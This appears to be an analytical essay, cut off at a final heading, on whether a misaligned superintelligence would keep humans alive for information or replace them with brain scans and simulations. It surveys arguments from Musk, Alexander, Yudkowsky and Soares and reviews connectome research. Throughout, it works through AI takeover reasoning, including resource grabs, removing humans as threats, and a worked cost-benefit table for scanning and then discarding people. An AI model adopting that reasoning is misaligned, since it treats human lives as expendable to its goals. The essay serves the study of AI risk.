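# Would a misaligned superintelligence need living humans, or would scans and simulations do?

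## What is the argument, and what would count as preserving humans?

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence far more capable than humans in nearly every domain, and it is misaligned if its goals are not the ones its makers intended. The replacement argument is that a misaligned superintelligence that wants information about humans can scan them, simulate them whenever it has a question, and let the originals die. It responds to the common hope that an AI with any curiosity would not drive humans extinct, because it would want to study the only species known to have built a technological civilisation. The entrepreneur Elon Musk has voiced a hope of this kind, and the writer Scott Alexander has disputed it.

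*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a literature survey by Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), notes that most writers don't define "superintelligence" exactly and instead use phrases such as "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". This vagueness matters here because an AI only slightly smarter than people might not know how to scan a brain. The replacement argument concerns an AI much more capable than that.

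### Why an AI without malice might destroy people

A superintelligence can be misaligned without appearing hostile. In *What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?*, Yampolskiy (2012) imagines a machine whose makers order it to make all people happy. Killing everyone would satisfy the order, since nobody would be left to be unhappy. Surgery that gives everyone a permanent smile might satisfy it too.

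A superintelligence could understand what its makers had meant and still pursue something else. Muehlhauser and Bostrom argue in *Why We Need Friendly AI* that a search for the best plan can serve any goal, so intelligence and motivation can vary independently. They add that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals even in humans, some of whom are clever and immoral.

A thing has terminal value for an agent if the agent wants it for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is a means to some other goal. "Wants" here means that the agent reliably acts to get the thing, whatever goes on inside it. The stock example in this literature is an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. Paperclips have terminal value for it, while steel and electricity have instrumental value. Humans have no terminal value for this AI, and they have instrumental value only as long as they help it make paperclips.

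Indifference of this sort is dangerous because people take up resources. In an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described this as an opportunity cost. As Caplan (2016) quotes him, a paperclip maximiser does not hate anyone, but it could turn the atoms in human bodies into paperclips, and leaving people alive means forgoing those paperclips. Caplan granted that AIs are not "automatically nice", but was unsure what to make of the related, more technical claims.

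The same argument applies to goals other than making paperclips. Sotala and Yampolskiy summarise work by Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom on why extra resources are useful for nearly any set of goals, and why an agent that protects itself is more likely to achieve its goals. An AI with an arbitrary goal would therefore tend to gather energy and matter and to remove threats. It could kill people without intending to, much as builders who clear a forest for houses harm animals they have nothing against. For example, if it surrounded the sun with machinery to collect the light, the Earth would freeze. It might also see humans as a threat, because they could build another superintelligence with different goals.

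### The idea that machines would need people

If indifference is the danger, an obvious comfort is the thought that machines could not manage without humans. The English author Samuel Butler raised this idea in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the Christchurch *Press* of 13 June 1863. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) places him among the writers who applied Darwin's ideas to technology almost as soon as *The Origin of Species* was out. Butler treated levers and pulleys as the primordial forms of mechanical life and asked what their descendants would mean for the human race. In a passage that Yampolskiy reprints, he reasoned that machines could not kill and eat people as people do sheep. They would need humans to deliver their young, a task he thought would "remain always in our hands", and also to feed the machines, mend them when they fell ill and deal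 with their dead.

Butler took little comfort from this. The same letter called for immediate war to the death against the machines. In a history of ideas about AI risk, Muehlhauser (2012) lists it under machine intelligence as a threat to humanity's existence, with giving up machines as the remedy. Butler's "always" also seems less plausible now, because a program can copy itself and nothing in principle stops an advanced AI from running the factories that make its hardware.

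In 2012 the researcher Kaj Sotala was drafting a survey of responses to AI risk. One category, "They Will Need Us", covered claims that AI is no great danger because it will always need something humans have and will preserve them for that reason. Sotala had few entries besides Butler, so he publicly asked for more. He excluded arguments that AIs would profit from trading with humans, because he already had plenty of those. He wanted arguments that an AI that destroyed humanity would lose something essentially irreplaceable. One reader suggested that superintelligences would keep humans as objects of study, and others immediately asked why study should require living humans.

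The category seems not to have caught on. Sotala and Yampolskiy's published survey gives it no heading among the proposals to do nothing or to integrate AI into society, where a reader would look for it. They do discuss the trade argument there. According to the principle of comparative advantage, two parties can gain from exchange even if one of them is better at everything. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that this assumes the AI lacks the will or the opportunity to eliminate humans and replace them with a better trading partner. They borrow an example from the economic historian Gregory Clark. Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924, after the internal combustion engine arrived. Every horse could have kept its job at a low enough wage, but that wage would not have paid for its feed.

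The same argument works against the claim that machines would need people for their knowledge or abilities, and Yampolskiy had already made it in 2012. He collected several things that machines might need humans for, including body heat, as in the film *The Matrix*, and the mathematical insight that Alan Turing thought would let a mathematician answer questions on which any given machine must fail. The most relevant here is knowledge of what it is like to be human, which a well-meaning machine would need to work out what a human would do. Yampolskiy objected that anyone defending such a claim would have to find a human property that a superintelligent machine could not simulate, and he thought it highly unlikely that one exists. Even if one did, he added, a single human might be enough to supply it, or possibly a dead one.

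That is the replacement argument in brief. Most of the disagreement is about two questions it leaves open, which are how good the simulation would have to be and what resources it would require.

### Five things "preserving humanity" can mean

A good deal of confusion comes from the word "preserve", which fits at least five quite different outcomes:

- Everyone lives on. The eight billion or so people now alive go on living and having children, whether or not they keep control of their affairs.
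- A small population lives on. The AI keeps perhaps a few thousand people in a reserve or a laboratory, and everyone else dies. The species survives and almost none of its members do.
- People exist only as scans. A scan is a stored record of a person's brain and body. It does nothing until something uses it, so in this outcome nobody is thinking, any more than the characters in a closed book are.
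- People exist as emulations. An emulation is a running simulation built from a scan, detailed enough to reproduce one person's thinking; many writers call it an upload. The AI might run it for a century, or for the ten seconds it takes to answer a question.
- Only general knowledge of humans remains. The AI has genomes, histories, libraries and statistical models of behaviour, but no record from which it could reconstruct any particular person.

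An AI that finds humanity too interesting to destroy may have reason to preserve much less than a living population, which is what people who hope for this usually picture. Yampolskiy records a common analogy with elephants, which humans could wipe out but instead spend money to protect, perhaps because elephant DNA might one day yield new medical treatments. But if the DNA is the reason, frozen tissue samples or a file of sequences would serve nearly as well as a herd. The herd stays alive because some people care about elephants. Yampolskiy also mentions a suggested rule that all intelligent agents should never destroy information, since each living being contains so much of it. An AI could follow that rule and still kill everyone, provided it scanned them first.

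The five outcomes don't specify how well the survivors would live. A reserve could be comfortable or dreadful, and so could an emulation's surroundings. Philosophers disagree about the separate question of whether a person whose scan the AI runs has survived in any sense that should matter to that person.

### The argument in four premises

With the outcomes apart, the replacement argument is short:

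1. The AI wants information about humans.
2. A scan can hold that information.
3. A simulation can answer what living people would answer.
4. Scans and simulations cost the AI less than living people do, or endanger it less.

Therefore the AI's want for information gives it no reason to keep people alive.

The first premise, that a superintelligence would want information about humans, is a concession to those who hope its curiosity would save humans. Anyone who rejects the premise gives up that hope, and the conclusion still stands. A defender of the hope has to accept the premise and dispute one of the other three.

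Storage and simulation need separate premises because an AI could have one without the other. With a perfect record of someone's brain but no way to run it, the AI could look up many facts about the person's anatomy, and perhaps some memories, but it could not find out how the person would react to future news. For that it would need to run something, which might be an emulation or a coarse simulation, a model that predicts how people behave without reproducing the workings of their brains. Which of them is good enough depends on the question. A coarse simulation might predict how many people in a crowd will run from a fire but be useless for predicting what one of them will dream about that night. Fidelity therefore means how closely a scan or simulation matches the original in the respects that matter for a given question. The AI would also need a way to know whether its fidelity was good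 enough. The natural method is calibration, which means checking the simulation against real people and correcting it, and this seems to require some real people, or at least good records of them.

The premise about cost covers danger as well as expense. Living people might sabotage the AI's machinery or build a rival AI, which a stored scan cannot do.

The replacement argument removes one reason for a misaligned AI to spare humans, but it does not show that the AI would kill them. Similarly, a city that has photographed every room of an old house has one less reason to keep it standing, but would still need a motive to demolish it, such as wanting the land. For a misaligned AI, that motive comes from the earlier argument about resources and threats, which could fail independently. The AI might also have reasons for sparing people that have nothing to do with information, and the replacement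 argument does not address those.

### The test

The premises as stated are all or nothing, and reality is unlikely to be. A scan might hold nearly everything of interest, and a simulation might be right most of the time. The question then becomes one of margins. Living humans are worth keeping for information only if the extra information they yield, beyond what scans and simulations yield, is worth more to the AI than the extra cost of keeping them. In symbols, write *V* for the value of the information and *C* for the cost, with the subscript *s* for scans and simulations alone and *s+h* for scans and simulations together with living humans. Then information gives the AI a reason to keep people alive only if

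*V*<sub>s+h</sub> − *V*<sub>s</sub> > *C*<sub>s+h</sub> − *C*<sub>s</sub>

Both sides are in units of whatever the AI is trying to achieve. The left side includes the chance that living people would answer some question the AI has not yet thought to ask; economists call the worth of keeping such a choice open its option value. The right side includes the land, energy and matter that people use up, the trouble of guarding them, and the harm they might do multiplied by the probability that they do it. (If keeping people allowed the AI to skip the scanning altogether, the saving would count in their favour.)

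The left side is the value that living humans would add beyond what the scans provide. It could be close to zero even if human history were unique and enormously valuable to the AI, because the scans might already have captured nearly all of that value.

Some invented numbers show how the test works. Suppose everything the AI could ever learn from humans is worth 1,000 units to it, and scans and simulations capture 990 of these while using resources worth 40. Keeping all eight billion people alive as well would add the missing 10 units. But it would also use resources worth 20 units elsewhere and carry a 1% chance that people build a rival that does 500 units of damage, an expected loss of 5. The AI would give up 25 units to gain 10, so information gives it no reason to keep them. If the simulations missed 40 units instead of 10, the AI would give up 25 to gain 40, and keeping everyone would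 be better for it than keeping no one.

With the better simulations, the AI could also keep only 10,000 people, using 2 extra units. We can assume this group supplies 8 of the missing 10, since most of what the simulations miss is presumably common to many people.

| What the AI keeps | Value of information | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans and simulations only | 990 | 40 | 950 |
| Scans, simulations and 10,000 people | 998 | 42 | 956 |
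| Scans, simulations and all eight billion people | 1,000 | 65 | 935 |

The small population easily passes the test, but the rest of humanity fails it because they would add only 2 units of information for another 23 units of cost. The result depends on the numbers chosen, but the example supports Yampolskiy's remark that one human might be enough. A flaw in the simulations would not by itself justify keeping everyone, because even the eight-billionth person would have to give the AI useful information that the others had not.

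## Why would a superintelligence want to know about humans?

A superintelligence's possible motives for learning about humans include predicting human opponents, satisfying curiosity, getting advice, and working out from its own origins what alien civilisations might be like. An AI fighting humanity needs different facts from one that collects interesting things, and needs them for a different length of time. How much the eight-billionth person could add therefore depends on the AI's motive.

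### Predicting human opponents

A misaligned AI that people could still switch off would want to know whether a government will cut the power to a data centre, which engineers have become suspicious, and whether anyone is building a rival. It would probably need detailed knowledge of a few thousand people in governments, armies and AI companies, and rough knowledge of how everyone else behaves in a crisis. The figure is a guess, but it seems unlikely that the AI would need to study all eight billion people closely.

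A misaligned superintelligence would need to predict its human opponents only while they could interfere with it. Killing them would also stop the interference, so the need to predict them gives it no reason to keep them alive. Scans would help little with this, because the AI would need predictions most during the struggle, when it presumably couldn't yet scan everyone, and it would already have won by the time it could.

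A superintelligence might still have a little of this motive after defeating humanity. If another AI had outlived the human engineers who built it, knowing how those engineers thought could help the superintelligence guess that AI's goals. But this applies to perhaps a few hundred people, and the rival AI's behaviour would be better evidence.

### Musk's case for curiosity

An AI that still wanted to know about humans after defeating them would need another motive, and the best-known candidate is curiosity. Elon Musk made curiosity the safety plan of xAI, the AI company he started in 2023. In a live audio talk that July, he called a "maximally curious and truth-seeking" AI the safest kind to build (quoted in Shin (2023), *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*). He reasoned that to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity", and that all the planets,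 moons and asteroids in the solar system combined are probably less interesting than we are.

Musk preferred this to programming an AI with moral rules, since someone would have to decide whose morality to use. He also worried that an AI trained to be good could flip into its opposite, because reversing an exact description of good behaviour gives you a description of bad behaviour. People call this the Waluigi effect, after Luigi's villainous double in Nintendo's video games.

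Two years later, Musk sounded less sure of the outcome. *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* (Hetzner, 2025) reports that at the launch of xAI's chatbot Grok 4, he thought AI would "most likely" be good for humanity. He said he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it would not be, because he would at least like to be alive to see it happen.

Musk gave a much fuller version of the curiosity argument in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. xAI's mission is to understand the universe. Musk argued that an AI with that mission would have to be curious about everything in the universe, including where humanity is going, so it would want humanity to continue. Patel objected that humans are also trying to understand the universe and haven't expanded the chimpanzees' territory. Musk answered that humans could have exterminated the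 chimpanzees but had set up protected zones for them instead.

Musk then argued that eliminating humanity would free up only enough material for a tiny number of extra robots or solar cells, identical to the ones the AI already had. In exchange, the AI would "lose the information associated with humanity" and never see how humanity might develop. He described this as a matter of probabilities, and said he didn't expect humans to control anything vastly more intelligent than themselves.

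He seems to have held much the same view when the biographer Walter Isaacson interviewed him that October. According to Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), an edited Chinese translation of the conversation, Musk expected a curious AI to regard human civilisation as a valuable specimen of evolution. He again compared humans to chimpanzees in a nature reserve, whom the AI would observe from a distance and mostly leave alone. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk says ‘people will find ways to be happy’* quotes him as saying "I hope AI is nice to us" in the same interview.

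The strongest part of Musk's case is his argument that eliminating humans would save an AI few resources but lose it a lot of information. The argument has the same form as the test in the previous section, and he may well be right that the saving would be small for an AI with a whole solar system to use. But he compares keeping humans with keeping nothing. An AI that scanned everyone first would still have the information people held on the day of the scan. It would lose only the chance to observe what humanity did next, and a simulation might supply that too, unless the only way to find out is to let it happen. Anyone who shares Musk's hope has to argue that avoiding this much smaller loss would be reason enough for the AI to keep humans alive.

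### Alexander's fruit flies

Alexander replied three days after the 2023 talk, in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*. He sympathised with Musk's reluctance to build one culture's morality into an AI, but he thought the plan wouldn't work and that the result would be bad if it did. To illustrate the second point, he noted that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, which rarely ends well for the flies.

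The longer version contains several objections. An AI could find humans interesting without wanting them to do well. It might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might also lose interest. Alexander writes that scientists have sometimes built colonies of very happy rats to see what would happen, and once they knew, they went back to timing how long rats struggle before they drown.

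Alexander also doubted that leaving society intact is an efficient way to study it. An AI could dissect a few thousand people, learn the basic principles, and then simulate humans in any contrived situation. If crude simulations took fewer resources and worked well enough, it would use those. His example of a crude simulation is the city-building game SimCity, whose citizens are little more than sets of preferences about traffic.

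He ended by predicting that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan all humans and vaporise the originals as "unnecessary and inconvenient". It would use the scans to run many low-fidelity simulations, and perhaps a few better ones, to learn the general principles of intelligent life. It would then simulate a trillion other entities of roughly that type, lose interest in the subject, and take the Earth apart to build a very large particle accelerator.

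This is the replacement argument with a claim about timing added, and it rests mostly on analogy. The fruit fly example is less gloomy than Alexander makes it. Biologists have studied fruit flies for more than a century without exhausting the subject, and laboratories still keep living stocks because no file or program can yet replace a fly in most experiments. Biologists' curiosity has therefore kept some flies alive, but in bottles, in strains the experimenters chose, and in tiny numbers compared with the wild population. If humans were to an AI what flies are to biologists, the likely outcome would be the small captive population from the previous section's list. Even that depends on the AI being unable to simulate people well enough, and Alexander assumes that it can.

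How many people a curious AI would want also depends on what it is curious about. If it wants general principles, Alexander's few thousand may be plenty. If it finds each life interesting in its own right, it would want information about everybody. In both cases, it would study people until something else interested it more.

Alexander's other objection was that nobody knows how to make an AI curious in the intended sense. Developers can reward an AI for acting curious, but many different goals would produce the same behaviour in training. He gives some examples of what the AI might really be after:

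- It might want to know the position of every atom in the solar system. An empty solar system is the easiest kind to know completely, so the AI might destroy this one.
- It might be curious about things that exist and indifferent to things that don't yet. It could then forbid people to have children, who would only complicate matters.
- It might measure interest by complexity, in the mathematical sense of how much information it takes to describe a thing exactly. Random noise scores higher than people do on this measure. A record of a thousand coin tosses needs a thousand bits, because no pattern allows a shorter description, while the regularities of English let a computer compress a page of a novel considerably. The AI might replace humans with static.

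He didn't think the Waluigi effect was a good reason to prefer curiosity to morality. He saw little evidence that it happens, and if it did, Musk's method would also risk backfiring, producing an AI that prefers boring moon dust to interesting cities.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, found a related confusion in the later version of Musk's argument, which treats understanding the universe and watching interesting things happen as the same goal. An AI that wanted to understand the universe could make progress by making it simpler. Mowshowitz points out that the question of where humanity will go is easiest to answer if the answer is "nowhere". He also complained that Musk compares humans only with trivial alternatives, such as rocks. An AI that maximises something will choose the best option it can find, and humans can be more interesting than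 rocks without being the best option.

### Could it build more interesting minds?

Patel had made a similar point to Musk in the interview. Even if humans are more interesting than rocks, he said, they may be less interesting than whatever the AI could turn them into. Musk answered that many copies of the same robot would add to the scale of intelligence but not its variety. But as Mowshowitz asks, why wouldn't an AI that wants variety build robots that differ from one another?

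Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the strongest form of this objection in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They first argue that a superintelligence would not feel curious at all. Human chess players need dedication and a drive to win, but chess programs beat them without either. Similarly, a superintelligence could form and test hypotheses without feeling anything like fascination. Any urges it did have would probably be very different from ours.

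Even if a superintelligence did end up with a taste for interesting things, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that there would be more interesting uses for our matter and energy. The AI could design other minds to study or talk to, and for almost any set of tastes, the most fascinating possible mind would not be human. If something very like a human did happen to be the most fascinating thing possible, they expect the outcome would probably be horrible.

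Some people hope that an AI would keep humans as advisers because diverse perspectives improve decisions. If Anyone Builds It's *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* answers that a superintelligence could get more diversity from a range of specially designed AI minds, which would also use less energy. It cites chess, where a human working with an AI plays better than a human alone but worse than an AI alone, and medical diagnosis, where doctors with AI help often do worse than the AI by itself.

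Chess and diagnosis have right answers that someone can check, so they are good evidence about humans as advisers but weaker evidence about humans as a subject of study. If the AI wants to know what a particular woman in Lagos remembers of her childhood, a cleverer adviser can't replace her, because her own memories are what it is studying.

An AI that learns without curiosity would not value knowledge for its own sake, but it would still value knowledge as a means to its goals. A paperclip maximiser, for example, has to learn whatever bears on making paperclips, which might include facts about humans. It would stop studying humans when nothing more it could learn would change what it does, whereas a curious agent could go on for as long as they stayed interesting.

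Nobody knows what kind of agent a superintelligence would be. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* (If Anyone Builds It), Yudkowsky and Soares use Grok as evidence that developers can't choose what kind they get. xAI instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if it could substantiate them, and in July 2025 the chatbot called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. This is decent evidence that instructions to today's chatbots can misfire badly, but weak evidence about what a much more capable system would find interesting, if anything. Yudkowsky and Soares add that successfully making an AI value truth would be no safer, because happy, healthy, free humans are an inefficient way to produce truths.

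The argument that a superintelligence could design better minds than ours works well if it only wants something interesting, but not if it wants facts about humans in particular. A detective who wants to know who committed a murder can't replace a dull witness with a more eloquent person who wasn't there. Similarly, designing stranger and cleverer minds would not tell a superintelligence how humans live or what they have done. The facts about humans that it would most plausibly have a use for concern how the AI itself came to exist.

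### Studying its own origins

In 2012, a reader told Sotala that superintelligences would keep humans as objects of study. The reader argued that a broad range of superintelligences would preserve their history and run simulations of it, because their own origins are a clue to what sort of aliens they might meet. This would apply even to an AI whose only goal was to accumulate gold atoms, since hostile aliens could take the gold. The reader didn't claim it for every superintelligence, or even for 99% of those that people are likely to build.

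Alexey Turchin, who writes about global catastrophic risks, applies the idea to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of aliens despite the many places they could have arisen. An AI would want to know whether civilisations are rare, common but short-lived, or good at hiding. Human history is the only example it has of a technological civilisation. By simulating how that history might have gone differently, the AI could estimate how often species like ours go on to build an AI, and what sort they build.

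A superintelligence could have this motive without a human-like psychology, which curiosity requires, and would still have it after defeating its opponents, when it no longer needed to predict them. It would mostly need historical information: how intelligence evolved, how societies industrialised, who built the AI and what they were trying to do. Much of this is already in libraries and company archives. The people who took part in the AI's development, perhaps some thousands of researchers, executives and officials, might add the most to that record.

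Beyond some point, more people would add very little, because all of them belong to the same civilisation. A crude model shows why. Suppose the AI wants to estimate how aggressive the average civilisation is, and it measures this in *n* people from one civilisation. Write σ<sub>b</sub><sup>2</sup> for the variance between civilisations and σ<sub>w</sub><sup>2</sup> for the variance among the people within one. The variance of the AI's estimate is then

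σ<sub>b</sub><sup>2</sup> + σ<sub>w</sub><sup>2</sup>/*n*

If the two variances are 4 and 100, studying 10,000 people gives 4.01, and studying all eight billion gives a little over 4.00000001. Studying more humans can't remove the 4. Studying a second civilisation would help far more, and accurate simulations of alternative histories might help too.

The value of such a study is also limited, because the AI wants the answer only to make a decision. Suppose that defences against aliens would take 10 units of resources to build, and that an attack on an undefended AI would destroy 100. Building them makes sense if an attack is more than 10% likely. The AI's initial estimate is 5%, so it builds nothing. It then considers a study of human history that has a one-in-five chance of raising the estimate to 25% and will otherwise lower it to zero. If the estimate rises, the AI spends 10 units to avoid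 an expected loss of 25, a gain of 15. The study is therefore worth a fifth of 15, or 3 units. A study that could only move the estimate to between 3% and 7% would be worth nothing, since the AI would build no defences either way.

Other readers in 2012 made a similar point without the arithmetic. One accepted that a superintelligence might want to predict aliens, but expected the research to use only a tiny part of an interstellar civilisation's resources, because each additional unit would yield fewer insights. This reader also warned that wanting to predict aliens would not lead a superintelligence to treat its subjects well. A faithful simulation of history would include the poverty and early deaths of most people who have ever lived.

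Another asked why this required living humans for long, when a single generation should yield more than enough data. The original proponent thought the study could last billions of years. Meeting hostile aliens might be fatal, so any clue about them is valuable, and an AI would find it difficult to learn everything that humans could reveal about them.

The best reply in the exchange was that even if there were always more to learn about humans, studying them would have to be a better use of the AI's next unit of resources than anything else. The AI would have several alternatives even for the narrow purpose of predicting aliens. It could study itself and other AIs, which would exist anyway, since it is more likely to meet alien AIs in space than the species that made them. It could design new life forms and test hypotheses on them, which is hard to do with human history because it happened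 only once. It could examine other species to learn about evolution. Or it could raise or simulate a few humans and vary their circumstances.

The proponent answered that history is valuable and irreplaceable, and that an AI would not casually throw away clues to its greatest future threat. Both claims seem right, but they are stronger reasons to keep records than to keep people.

 

The past is the irreplaceable part of what an AI could learn from humans. Living people carry it only as memories, which fade and disappear when they die, so an AI that cared about its origins would have a reason to copy them early. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that an AI might value its history in this way, perhaps even as something to sell to aliens. They point out that it could then preserve our brains in amber, or keep a digital file of how our atoms used to be arranged.

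## Could a scan hold everything worth knowing about a person?

A file recording how a person's atoms were arranged would contain far more than an AI is likely to need. An adult body has about 7 × 10<sup>27</sup> atoms, and a large share of them are in water that the body replaces within weeks. An AI could leave out most of this data and lose almost nothing of interest, provided it knew which details mattered for what it wanted to find out.

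### What a scan would have to record

Neurons are the brain cells that carry electrical signals, and synapses are the junctions where one neuron passes a signal to another. A complete map of both is a connectome. A scan could stop well short of that, or go well beyond it:

| What the scan records | What the AI could learn from it | What it still wouldn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Genome | Ancestry, inherited diseases, how evolution built the human body | Anything the person learned (identical twins have different memories) |
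| Wiring: which neurons connect to which | How human brains are organised, and perhaps how evolved intelligence works | How strongly each neuron affects the next |
| Strength of each connection | Probably most memories and skills | How readily each neuron responds, and how learning would change it |
| Molecular state of the cells | Mood, alertness, how the brain would adapt to new experience | What the senses and hormones are telling the brain |
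| Body and surroundings | How the person would act in a real situation | What happens to them afterwards |

An AI that studied humans to guess what aliens are like could learn much of what it needed from the first two rows. Several thousand genomes and a few connectomes would help it understand how intelligence evolved. An AI that wanted the childhood memories of the woman in Lagos would need more, because she may never have told anyone about them.

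Written records can't replace a brain scan for this purpose. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. If you asked it about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably invent something plausible, whereas a true emulation would find the memory or report that there wasn't one.

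*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists, and 70.5% agreed that long-term memories are maintained mainly by the brain's wiring and the strength of its synapses. They did not agree on which physical features are critical. A poll is weak evidence about the brain, and the experiments leave some doubt too. *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (Abraham, Jones and Glanzman, 2019) found that the vast majority of studies supported a role for synapses but that conclusive evidence was still missing. The review *Structural, Synaptic, and Epigenetic Dynamics of Enduring Memories* considers another candidate, epigenetic changes, which are chemical marks inside a cell that alter which genes it uses.

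Cells that carry no signals of their own may also matter. According to Technology Networks' *Researchers Map the Location of More Than 10 Million Cells*, scientists at Johns Hopkins have located the cells in mouse brains that wrap nerve fibres in myelin, a sheath that speeds up signals. Mice keep adding these cells as they age, for an especially long time in regions key to memory. A scan that ignored myelin could get the timing of signals wrong.

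A superintelligence could settle many of these doubts by experiment. It could train animals, scan them, and see which details it needed to work out from the scans what they had learned. Until then, it would be safer to record more detail than seemed necessary.

### How far brain mapping has got

Laboratories have mapped the complete wiring of only a few very small animals. The usual method starts with a dead brain. Technicians preserve it with chemicals, stain it with heavy metals, cut it into slices some tens of nanometres thick, and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.

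The first complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain has roughly 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, according to *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), a research roadmap. Two newer maps, one of a female and one of a male, add the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord. Google and the Janelia Research Campus made the male map with several partners, and Januszewski and Jain (2026) presented it that September in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map*. One AI model filled in the small gaps between blocks of tissue, according to International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*, so even this map includes a little guesswork.

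The newspaper reports more than 300 million connections in the male fly. Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, counts 124 million among 166,700 neurons. The lower figure covers only neurons that people have proofread, which probably explains part of the gap.

Researchers have mapped only fragments of mammal brains. The MICrONS consortium mapped a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about 0.2% of its brain, and found some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. It also recorded activity in about 75,000 neurons while the mouse was alive, so researchers can compare what neurons did with how they were connected. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the images fill more than a petabyte, or a million gigabytes. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre and came from epilepsy surgery. Software identified around 16,000 cells in it, but the first release included only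 104 that people had fully checked.

Human proofreading is the main expense in scanning a brain. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and proofreading another $7–21 billion. Better software has since cut the proofreading needed. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human brain emulation a few decades away. Such forecasts are based on human scientists doing the work, so we can infer little from them about how long a superintelligence would take.

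### Why the roundworm is still hard to emulate

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a millimetre long and has about 300 neurons. John White, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues published a map of its wiring in 1986 after 15 years of work. They traced the neurons by hand on photographic prints because the computer they had bought for the job was too weak. They found about 5,000 synapses, 2,000 junctions with muscles, and 600 gap junctions, which connect cells electrically.

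The worm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and a laptop can easily simulate that many simple ones. Yet almost 40 years after the worm's wiring was mapped, *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) says that simulations of its whole brain have only recently begun to work, imperfectly and for a limited range of behaviours. Sceptics ask how anyone can hope to emulate a bigger brain, as the website of the State of Brain Emulation Report (2025) notes.

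The 1986 map doesn't show how strong each synapse is or how each neuron responds to its inputs. Researchers have measured these properties electrically in only a few of the worm's cells. The map is also a composite of several worms, and Zanichelli and colleagues note that 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two individuals.

Worm neurons also communicate outside the wiring. The worm's genes code for over 300 neuropeptides, small molecules that spread between cells and change the cells' behavior. In 2023 researchers activated neurons with light and watched how others responded, across 23,433 pairs. The signals often didn't follow the wiring map, because some travelled outside the synapses.

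The best models fill these gaps with educated guesses. BAAIWorm, from 2024, simulates 136 neurons in a virtual body and reproduces the worm's zigzag crawl. Its makers checked their model cells against recordings from five real neurons, then adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled a real worm's. Another team ignored the wiring and trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks could predict a worm's brain activity for about 20 seconds. Extending that to two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

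The new fly models make it easier to see exactly what a wiring map lacks. In a typical one, the effect of neuron *i* on neuron *j* is

*w*<sub>ij</sub> = *s*<sub>i</sub> × *n*<sub>ij</sub> × *k*

Here *n*<sub>ij</sub> is the number of synapses between neurons *i* and *j*, *s*<sub>i</sub> is +1 if neuron *i* excites other neurons and −1 if it inhibits them, and *k* is the voltage each synapse contributes. The map supplies *n*<sub>ij</sub>, and software predicts *s*<sub>i</sub> from the images. But the map doesn't contain *k*, so modellers choose one value and apply it to every synapse. Muñoz Arias used 0.275 millivolts for the female fly and 0.18 for the male, the largest values that kept the activity selective.

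Even this crude rule reproduces some behaviour. In a simulated body, both flies extended their mouthparts when they tasted sugar, and their legs resisted a push. But neither could stand up, walk on six legs or fly stably without controllers that were not part of the fly's wiring.

In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) report that their model of the female fly reached 95% of 32 odour sources, while a version with shuffled wiring reached only 18%. But when Muñoz Arias rebuilt the experiment, the navigation came from a hand-written rule, and the network supplied only a single number for how attractive a smell was. Both results could be right, since shuffled wiring would presumably get that number wrong. In that case, the wiring determined whether the simulated fly approached a smell, but the rule determined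 how it steered.

Minnick and colleagues also had to adjust parts of the network by hand. An escape signal reached the neuron for the jump muscle only after they added an electrical connection that the map had missed. To get a realistic response to odours, they cut the output of one class of neuron to 15% of what the map implied.

Training can supply the missing numbers instead. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) builds the fly's wiring into a controller that learns to move a simulated body. But training finds numbers that work, which may not be the fly's own. The difference would matter a great deal to an AI interested in individuals. Many settings of a human connectome might produce someone who walks and talks, but very few of them would give back the woman in Lagos with her memories intact.

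Zanichelli and colleagues suggest that researchers could record brain activity in small animals, map the same animals' brains, and learn a rule that predicts a neuron's behaviour from its structure. They could then apply the rule to brains that are too big to record. A superintelligence could do the same with people. It would need living subjects while it worked out the rule, but if the rule held for human neurons in general, it wouldn't need to record everybody.

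### Why current scans kill

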